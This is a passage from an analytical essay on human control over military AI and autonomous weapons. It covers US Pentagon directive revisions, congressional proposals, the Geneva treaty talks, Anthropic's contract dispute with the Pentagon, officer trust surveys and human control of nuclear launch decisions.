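Weapons exempt from this senior review include semi-autonomous weapons and supervised defensive systems that fire only at objects, such as a gun that protects a ship from missiles. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to report any such waiver to Congress within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. Outsiders know little about how strict the reviews are. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has said little about which weapons the process has covered.

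The 2012 and 2023 versions differ in several details.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for design | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | The same |
| Who can intervene | A "human operator" | An "operator", defined as a person |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time and geographic area |
| Lost radio link | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not choose new targets | No separate rule |
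| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Those that protect crewed bases, ships and vehicles | Also those that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles |

The American standard barely changed on paper in its first ten years. The 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person, so the removal of "human" is less alarming than it looks. Dropping the rule on lost links also has a limited effect, because a drone designed to choose new targets when jammed would count as autonomous and would normally need senior approval. The wider exemption for defensive weapons does loosen the policy, although the limit on area is stricter. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the directive an inadequate response to the risks, but found that the revision did not radically change the original policy.

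The directive's scope may matter more than its wording, because it covers only weapons and so leaves out most targeting decision-support software. According to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, cited by Just Security, US forces used Maven in the 2019 operation that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, so the Pentagon was already using such software when it revised the directive in 2023. The directive would require senior officials to approve a drone that chose one target by itself, but not a program that proposed a thousand targets to a hurried officer. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system.

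### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. No revised text appears to have been made public by early December, so nobody outside the government can say whether the standard of human judgement has changed. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some of the new rules may never become public.

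The memorandum specifies little about what the new directive should require of people. It states that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy", and it makes commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties. It also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it as needed. This is close to a definition of supervision, but it doesn't require that a person be able to act before the weapon hits something. A team that studied failed attacks each evening and changed the software overnight could arguably meet the definition.

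Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week later to warn against a rushed revision (Gallego 2026). He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new text shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the aircraft-identification experiment and worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried, telling NOTUS that the armed forces would insist on reliable weapons anyway. That is plausible for weapons that might hit their own side, but less reassuring about errors that harm only people on the other side, which an army may never learn about.

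The Pentagon must now review the directive every year, whereas more than ten years passed between the first version and the 2023 revision. Annual reviews could help the rules keep up with the technology, but they also give officials more opportunities to lower the standard in small steps, which is how Bode and Watts think practice eroded in air defence.

Bloomberg reported in the same month that the Pentagon had updated its doctrine on choosing targets. Doctrine sets out how staff officers do their work, so it may affect reviews of targets more directly than a directive about weapon design. According to Life.ru, a state-funded Russian outlet, Bloomberg found that AI would play a more important role in the process. Life.ru's summary does not support its headline, which said the Pentagon would entrust the choice of targets to AI. Software can propose more targets while a person still approves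 each one.

### What Congress may add

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons in its draft of the defence bill for 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing review process into law. The Pentagon could then no longer change these requirements by rewriting a directive. The draft would also partly define the phrase. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, receive adequate data about it, and intervene or end its attack. The weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets.

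The committee based most of this on a 2026 U.S. Senate bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill would require personnel to "consistently monitor" deployed autonomous weapons that use AI. Taken literally, that would rule out letting such a weapon search for targets after it loses contact. A weapon that destroys itself when the link fails might still satisfy the separate requirement for a way to end an attack. Much would depend on how the Pentagon interpreted the wording.

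The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. Its most useful provision may be a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which might include the successful interventions that accident inquiries miss. But the draft gives much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds. An expert quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) called the provision a step forward, but feared that without accountability mechanisms it might preserve only the appearance of human control.

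Both chambers' proposals also extend beyond weapons to military planning. The Senate draft would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without appropriate human judgement but, according to NOTUS, does not describe what that judgement would look like. The House committee's version would have the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, which would address the gap that leaves Maven outside the directive. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, one analyst called this extension a "big change".

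None of these clauses is law yet, so they show what some legislators want but do not bind the Pentagon. In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include such protections, and the bill was still before Congress in early December.

### Meaningful human control and the Geneva talks

Many governments and campaigners want a stricter international standard, usually called "meaningful human control". In some accounts, even this standard doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it in 2018. First, the system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Second, its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands the system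 and their own responsibility for it.

A naval gun could meet both conditions if it reliably fired only at missiles and its captain understood when it might fail. A bombing that an officer approved after 20 seconds might not meet them if he had no idea why the software had chosen the target. By this test, the officer could have less control than the person who only switched on the gun. But the conditions are hard to turn into law because an inspector cannot easily check whether a weapon responds to moral reasons.

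The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed more concrete rules since 2021. They would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and those designed or used to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, they would limit the targets and the duration, area and number of attacks, and require a human supervisor who can intervene in time. Phalanx could probably meet these terms when defending a ship far from civilian traffic. Harpy probably could not, since nobody can call it off while it searches. The rules would generally not apply to a Ukrainian drone that homes in on a tank its pilot has chosen, even if it flies the last 20 seconds alone.

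The American phrase "human judgment" is less restrictive than "control" because an officer can exercise all of that judgment before the weapon is activated. The practical difference is smaller than the debate over wording suggests, since both the directive and the ICRC would limit where and for how long a weapon may attack. They differ most over weapons that attack people. The ICRC would ban these, whereas the directive only requires senior review.

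Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, they failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The conference instead gave a group of experts until the end of 2028 to write an international instrument. Member states will not decide whether the instrument is binding until it has been drafted.

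Russia's argument has some basis, because the law of war already requires people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. But what is feasible depends partly on the time available, so a faster campaign could lead to less verification without any change in the law. Most of the governments in Geneva held that the law of war was not written with automated targeting in mind.

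Ambassador Julien Thöni of Switzerland, who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that governments had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately. Both reactions are reasonable, because the experts now have a mandate to write rules, but the countries that blocked a treaty this year can also block a binding text in 2028. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, but that support makes little difference while any member can block an agreement.

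A treaty might also not cover the software at the centre of the disputes over Gaza and Iran. The talks concern autonomous weapons, whereas Lavender and Maven propose targets that people formally approve. SIPRI observes that governments have paid more attention to other military uses of AI since 2023, but mostly in separate forums.

### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

A supplier can also restrict how an army uses its product. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that contracts for AI models allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused that term for Claude. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the company was willing to adapt its policies for the Pentagon but not to permit mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national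 defence but that today's models were "simply not reliable enough" to run them.

The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued. The Arms Control Association calls the measures unprecedented against a prominent American technology firm. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither settled how far the government may go in punishing a supplier that refuses its terms.

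The June memorandum, which does not name Anthropic, then turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, or disable or materially change it without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

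The Pentagon has a serious argument against letting suppliers set rules for the military use of their models. Commanders answer to an elected government for their use of force, while a company's executives do not. Troops could also be in danger if a supplier withdrew its software or objected to a mission halfway through a war. An army that buys models from five companies would have to follow five sets of rules, which the companies could change.

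Anthropic's side also has a strong argument, because a contract that allows "any lawful use" restricts the customer only as much as the law does. The requirement for human judgement comes mainly from a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can revise, and the president ordered it to do that three months after the dispute began. A supplier may also know better than its customer how often its model fails. But contract terms are hard to enforce on classified work, because the supplier may not be able to see how the customer uses the model.

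OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon soon after Anthropic's refusal. The published terms bar the use of OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed. If that reading is right, later changes to Pentagon policy would not weaken the restriction.

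The clause Anthropic defended concerned a possible future use more than a known one. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any similar model inside autonomous weapons. In the war with Iran, the military used Claude within Maven, and people formally approved the strikes. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would therefore not have given those people more time or better information.

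## Whether weapons follow the civilian path

Many programmers now let software check most of an agent's commands and see only a few themselves. Anthropic's ban would matter more if armed forces began to handle attacks the same way. That change depends on whether the pressures that led companies to supervise individual actions less also exist in war.

### The case for a shared path

One such pressure is a shortage of people. An article in War Room (2024), the US Army War College's online journal, argues that demographic limits make military AI essential for some states that want to keep projecting power. But a shortage of pilots is a reason to automate flying, not necessarily the decision to attack. Suppose a drone flies for 30 minutes and choosing its target takes one minute. If software handles the rest of the flight, one person can choose targets for up to 30 drones, as long as no two need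 a decision at once.

Armed forces and companies also buy from the same suppliers. Claude writes software for businesses and is used within Maven to help plan strikes. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), the Geneva Centre for Security Policy expects weapons that use AI to share the faults of self-driving cars, such as poor handling of uncertainty and defects that stay hidden until something unusual happens. It therefore calls generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons, though it prefers strict testing to a ban.

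The roboticist Noel Sharkey argued in 2012 that nobody can write a definition of "civilian" precise enough for a computer to apply. Machine learning has weakened this argument, because software can now learn categories that nobody has defined. But civilian industry still has little reason to develop software that tells soldiers from civilians, because a self-driving car, for example, has to avoid both.

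The best-known argument that weapons will follow the civilian path is the advantage of speed. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger now at the Center for a New American Security, expects this advantage to push people out of the loop eventually. According to a summary by Rodriguez, who interviewed him, he thinks it will take decades to reach a "battlefield singularity", where war moves too fast for human thought. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Scharre compares the danger to a stock market crash caused by trading algorithms, though no outside authority can halt a war the way exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast.

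Armed forces may be slow to follow this path. Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) lists eight obstacles, including cultural inertia, testing requirements and the difficulty of making systems work together. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that how fast armed forces absorb AI matters more than how fast AI improves. These are good reasons to expect a delay, but weaker reasons to think that armed forces will not eventually follow the civilian path. Robotaxis also took many years to get from the first prototypes to a commercial service.

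Trust may also grow through use. Liu and Xu argue that every technological breakthrough, from mechanical controls to decision support, has increased people's trust in machines. Scharre said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that autonomy is arriving in weapons much as it did in cars, which gained cruise control, lane keeping and automatic braking one at a time. Bode and Watts describe a similar series of small steps in air defence.

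However, trust in one kind of weapon does not necessarily carry over to others. Michael Horowitz points out in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that dozens of armed forces have fielded autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. Yet when SIPRI made its count in 2017, automatic fire was common against missiles but not against people or vehicles. If use were enough to spread trust, automatic fire should have become common against those targets too by then. Bode and Watts would reply that loitering munitions show this has begun to happen.

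### Why war might be different

A robotaxi company can learn from its first million miles because the next million will be much the same. In war, the enemy changes the conditions on purpose. If software recognises 99% of tanks in tests, the enemy can hide its tanks under nets and put decoys in the open, which makes the test result a poor guide to the software's accuracy in combat. Fraudsters and hackers also adapt to civilian systems, so the difference is one of degree. It is smallest for missile defence, because a missile has to fly fast towards a ship to hit it, which limits how well an enemy can disguise the missile.

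Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues for this reason that autonomous weapons may work over open sea or at high altitude but not in close ground combat. Ramos led a US Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were approaching, so Ramos authorised the platoon to fire. They fired at the wrong place and two Rangers were wounded. The story is weak evidence that people judge better than machines, since a person made the mistake. Ramos accepts that software that flagged contradictions between the sources might have helped, but still wants a person to make the final decision.

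Armed forces also often do not learn whether they attacked the right target, which can make a machine seem more reliable than it is. Suppose an army attacks 1,000 people identified by a machine, 100 of them wrongly, and later learns the truth about 50 chosen at random. It will find about five mistakes. A commander who counts only known mistakes will put the error rate at 0.5%, when it is really 10%. Missing feedback could therefore lead to less supervision in war than in civilian life, where injured passengers and wrongly billed claimants tend to complain, even though people usually treat it as a reason for armed forces to be cautious.

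Mistakes in war kill people, which makes human checks more valuable. But the delay from checking can also kill, as when a crew takes too long to fire at an incoming missile. The people who decide how much to check also face few of the consequences when the victims are on the other side, whereas victims' families can sue when a driverless car kills someone.

Commanders want weapons they can control, which is perhaps the best reason to expect a different path. CNAS (2026), the think tank where Scharre works, notes that after Patriots shot down a second friendly aircraft in 2003, the US military effectively took them offline for the rest of the invasion. That choice was easier than it would be in a heavier war because Iraq was firing few missiles. Just Security finds no report that the United States authorises fully autonomous offensive weapons, although the Pentagon has not said so directly.

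But the War Room article argues that autonomous weapons appeal to totalitarian governments because soldiers can disobey or stage a coup. Unlike a taxi company, such a government would have this reason to remove people from decisions.

The law of war places duties on people. They must verify a target before an attack and call off the attack if they learn that it is unlawful. Sharkey has proposed a five-level scale, which shows that many arrangements might be said to satisfy these duties. At the first level, a person deliberates about the target before starting the attack. At the second, the person chooses from a list that software proposes, and at the third, software picks one target for the person to approve. The fourth level allows only a short time for a veto, and the fifth involves no person at all. Sharkey warns that automation bias is a serious risk at the third level, even though a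 person approves every attack.

The strongest reply to the legal argument is that people can meet their duties by setting limits in advance. CNAS gives two examples from cyberwarfare, where nobody can recall malware once it has spread. Stuxnet, which targeted Iranian centrifuges, infected computers in 150 countries, but its built-in safeguards prevented collateral damage. The Russian worm NotPetya had no such safeguards and caused $10 billion of damage. Limits in software can work without human supervision if the attacker wants to limit the damage.

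Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a law that would give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. The proposal lets commanders waive the rule and makes exceptions for time-critical defence. These are needed because a missile flying at 900 metres a second covers 4.5 kilometres in five seconds. For other attacks, five seconds is a quarter of the 20 seconds an Israeli officer reportedly spent on each target in Gaza. A minimum that short could make a nominal review look adequate.

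### Three matched pairs

Comparing similar tasks is a better test than comparing all weapons with all civilian machines.

| Pair | What moved | Civilian evidence | Military evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic train protection and close-range ship guns | Approval of each action: down to almost none | Strong: the US regulator counted 57,536 route miles of track with the system by the end of 2020 | Good on numbers built, poor on use: no public record of time in automatic mode |
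| Delivery drones and attack drones | Machines per person: up | Strong: from one per pilot to more than 20, under published exceptions | Weak: a press report on one Ukrainian unit, which went from a third of a drone per person to one |
| Welfare risk scores and target lists | Formal approval: unchanged. Quality of checking: apparently poor, trend unknown | Fair: outside investigators found that Dutch officials could not see why a score was high | Weak: anonymous officers describe very short reviews, and the Israeli military disputes this |

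Automatic train protection compares a train's speed and position with the signals, and applies the brakes if the driver does not. The US Congress required a version of it on many lines in 2008, after a driver near Los Angeles missed a red signal and 25 people died. Like a ship's gun in automatic mode, it makes a few simple checks and acts before a person could, without anyone approving each action.

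The two systems affect supervision very differently, though. Train protection supervises a person who still drives the train, while the ship's gun took over the gunner's job. The gun's mistakes can also be more dangerous than mistaken braking, which usually only delays a train. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx gun shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target, and the crew survived only because they ejected.

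Military and civilian drones both now need fewer people each, but delivery companies have reduced staffing much further. Jamming and enemy fire are obvious reasons, and timing may be another. If one person supervises 20 delivery drones and each needs 10 seconds of attention at some point in a 20-minute flight, the person has 200 seconds of work spread over 20 minutes. If 20 attack drones reach their targets within the same minute and each target takes 10 seconds to check, the person has only 60 seconds for the same amount of work and can check six targets. An army that wants one person to supervise all 20 must stagger the attacks, approve targets earlier or let the drones decide.

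In the Dutch benefits scandal and in Gaza, a person approved each case, so counting approvals would show no decline in human supervision. The main difference is that Dutch parents could appeal errors, talk to journalists and eventually help bring down a government, whereas a man killed by mistake cannot contest his place on a target list. If errors come to light less often in war, weak review can last longer there.

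These pairs were easy to match because the tasks are alike, so they cannot show how many weapons have a close civilian counterpart. Some military tasks, such as an infantry squad's search of a house, have no close civilian counterpart.

### What officers accept

If trust grows through use, surveys of officers should eventually show it. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a fictional war, with randomly varied features, and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means neither trust nor distrust.

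Officers' average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for those that shared control with a person. They therefore preferred some human control, but on average they slightly trusted even the fully autonomous systems. Other features mattered more, with trust at 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.47 for those that caused the most civilian deaths. Full autonomy reduced trust more when the system's purpose was to carry out strikes.

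Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, an earlier article by Lushenko, puts the sample at nearly 100 officers, who do not represent the US military as a whole. In November 2023, nearly 500 cadets training at American universities took the same survey. They trusted AI more than the officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate systems that contributed a lot to the mission. If the cadets keep these views, trust will rise as they replace their seniors, but they may become more cautious with experience. Stated trust can also differ from behavior. The West Point cadets who identified aircraft followed wrong advice less often than civilians did.

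Officers' trust did not depend on whether China or Russia had also adopted the technology. This seems to be evidence against the idea that competition will lead armed forces to supervise less, but an officer can use a system without trusting it. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, calls this gap between use and trust a serious problem. Competition could therefore affect which systems officers approve before it affects their trust in them.

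A Finnish survey gives some support to that possibility. For *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen surveyed 134 officers on the Finnish general staff course between 2023 and 2025, 69% of those invited. The officers strongly supported using AI for demanding tasks if people stayed on the loop. In many of their comments, however, they wanted stricter control, with a person making the final decision on lethal force.

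By autumn 2025, opinion had shifted noticeably on whether to restrict AI to routine data collection and monitoring. Most respondents now favoured using AI as widely as possible, and argued that limits would only give the adversary an advantage. This is rare evidence of change over time, and it fits the competition theory. But different officers took the course each year, and the question was not about whether a weapon should fire without approval.

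### Nuclear launch

Time pressure alone is not enough to remove people from decisions. The nuclear powers have kept people in the decision to launch for decades, even though they could have very little time to make it. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine can take less than half that. After officers have detected and assessed an attack, a president might have only a few minutes to respond.

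In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that five American missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Reflected sunlight had triggered the satellite warning. Unlike the Patriot crews of 2003, Petrov had independent grounds to doubt the computer.

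The Soviet Union came closest to automating a launch with Perimeter, a system that entered service in the mid-1980s. Its leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how it was meant to work. In a crisis, the leadership would switch the system on. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and communications with the leadership failed, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles.

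According to Hoffman, Soviet planners considered a version of Perimeter without the officers and rejected it. Much of the evidence comes from interviews with former insiders, and some accounts describe a more automatic system. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said Perimeter was still in service, but outsiders cannot check how it works today.

Perimeter may have made hasty decisions less likely. A leader who was unsure about a warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. The officers in the bunker, however, would have known only that the instruments showed explosions and that nobody was answering. That would have given them little basis for refusing to launch, so their supervision might have been largely nominal.

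Rodriguez summarises Scharre's concern about automating nuclear command as the "always/never dilemma": the weapons must always work when a leader authorises their use, and never otherwise. Perimeter addressed the first requirement, and officers stayed in the bunker as a safeguard for the second.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists similar statements by all five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, and by India and Pakistan. The United States renewed its commitment in May 2026, under President Trump, promising to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Russia said in its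 report for the treaty's 2026 review conference that human judgement plays a decisive role. India told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that such decisions would remain under human control.

The differences in wording between these statements could matter. The American promise covers the information that reaches the president as well as the launch. The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision, so it would allow software to assess an attack by itself and present the president with a conclusion. China's November 2025 white paper says that humans must bear "ultimate responsibility" and that weapons must be under human control, but a person can bear responsibility for a decision they barely influenced.

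The Arms Control Association notes that governments have no agreed definitions and are not discussing how to enforce the principle. Perry World House adds that governments readily disavow launch by algorithm but have not formally committed to renouncing it. European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* suggests that human control should, at a minimum, require leaders to know which assessments came from AI, be able to challenge them, and have the authority and time to disregard them. Time is the hardest of these to guarantee. In September 2026, American and Chinese experts proposed safeguards that build on the 2024 statement. They were concerned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to decide how to respond, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for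 military AI* (2026).

Nuclear launch shows that time pressure alone does not remove people from decisions, but it differs from most uses of weapons in almost every other way. A country needs very few people to make the decision, so it has no shortage of operators. No machine can build up a record of successful launches that would give people reason to trust it. A mistaken launch would probably bring destruction on the country that made it, so its leaders have strong reason to insist on careful checks. An army with 10,000 attack drones has too few pilots, uses its drones often enough to build up a record, and mostly harms other people when it makes mistakes.

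The case is a better guide to other rare decisions that could backfire on those who make them, such as whether to start a war or disable another country's power grid. Even there, it applies only if leaders are able to wait. Submarines that an enemy cannot find allow a country to absorb an attack and retaliate later, so its leaders do not have to act on the first warning. If better sensors made the submarines easy to find, leaders would have more reason to want a system like Perimeter, perhaps without the officers in the bunker.
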